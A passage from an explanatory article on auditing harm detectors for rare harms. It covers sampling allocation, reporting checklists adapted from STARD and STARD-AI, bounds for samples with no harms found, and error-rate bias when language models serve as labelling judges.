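| Bands, in proportion to harm | Misses in the high band, to within about 85 | About 10,800 misses in a clean low band | The same, and a low band with almost no harm if the auditor relies on a clean result |

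For this population, I would use Neyman allocation and publish an exact lower bound beside the estimate. Without a trustworthy second classifier, using two samples is simpler and doesn't weaken the guarantee.

### What an audit report should state

Medical researchers have had a checklist for this kind of study since 2003. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists the current 30 items for reporting how accurately a test detects a disease. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items for AI tests, including how researchers handled their datasets.

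A checklist does not ensure good reporting. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy* examined 114 studies published in a radiology journal in 2015 and 2019. Fewer than 20% gave the table of test results against true diagnoses, or explained how they had chosen the sample size. Evaluations that use language-model judges often leave out even more. They typically give a single figure with no interval, according to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

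Adapted to rare harms, a report on a detector's recall should state:

- which items the audit covered, which ones earlier filters had removed, and whether it counted items or views
- the detector's version and cutoff, whether its developers fixed both before the audit, and how many earlier audits it had been through
- the size of each sampled group, the number of labels and harms found in it, and each item's chance of selection if that varied within the group
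- how the auditor chose the number of labels, and whether any early results changed the plan
- who labelled the items, what they knew about the detector's verdicts, and what happened to skipped items and disagreements
- estimated recall with its interval, the method behind the interval, and which sources of error it includes
- for every group with no harms in its sample, the number of harms it could still contain and what recall would then be
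- how far recall would move under plausible rates of human error, in both directions
- who paid for the audit, and whether they could influence the labels or the decision to publish

*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that inference about many unseen events has to account for their number. For example, if a report gives separate 95% ceilings for ten kinds of harm, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 40% even when the errors are independent. Using about 5.3/n instead of 3/n as the ceiling for each clean sample keeps that chance at or below 5%.

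If a language model did some of the labelling, the report should also give the model's hit rate and false positive rate, with intervals, and say which detector's items were used to estimate them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of error rates for two systems can reverse their ranking. On biology questions, one AI model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another. After a Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates, one judge's labels put the more accurate model 33 points behind and another's put it 22 points behind, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. An auditor comparing two detectors this way could confidently recommend the one that misses more harm.
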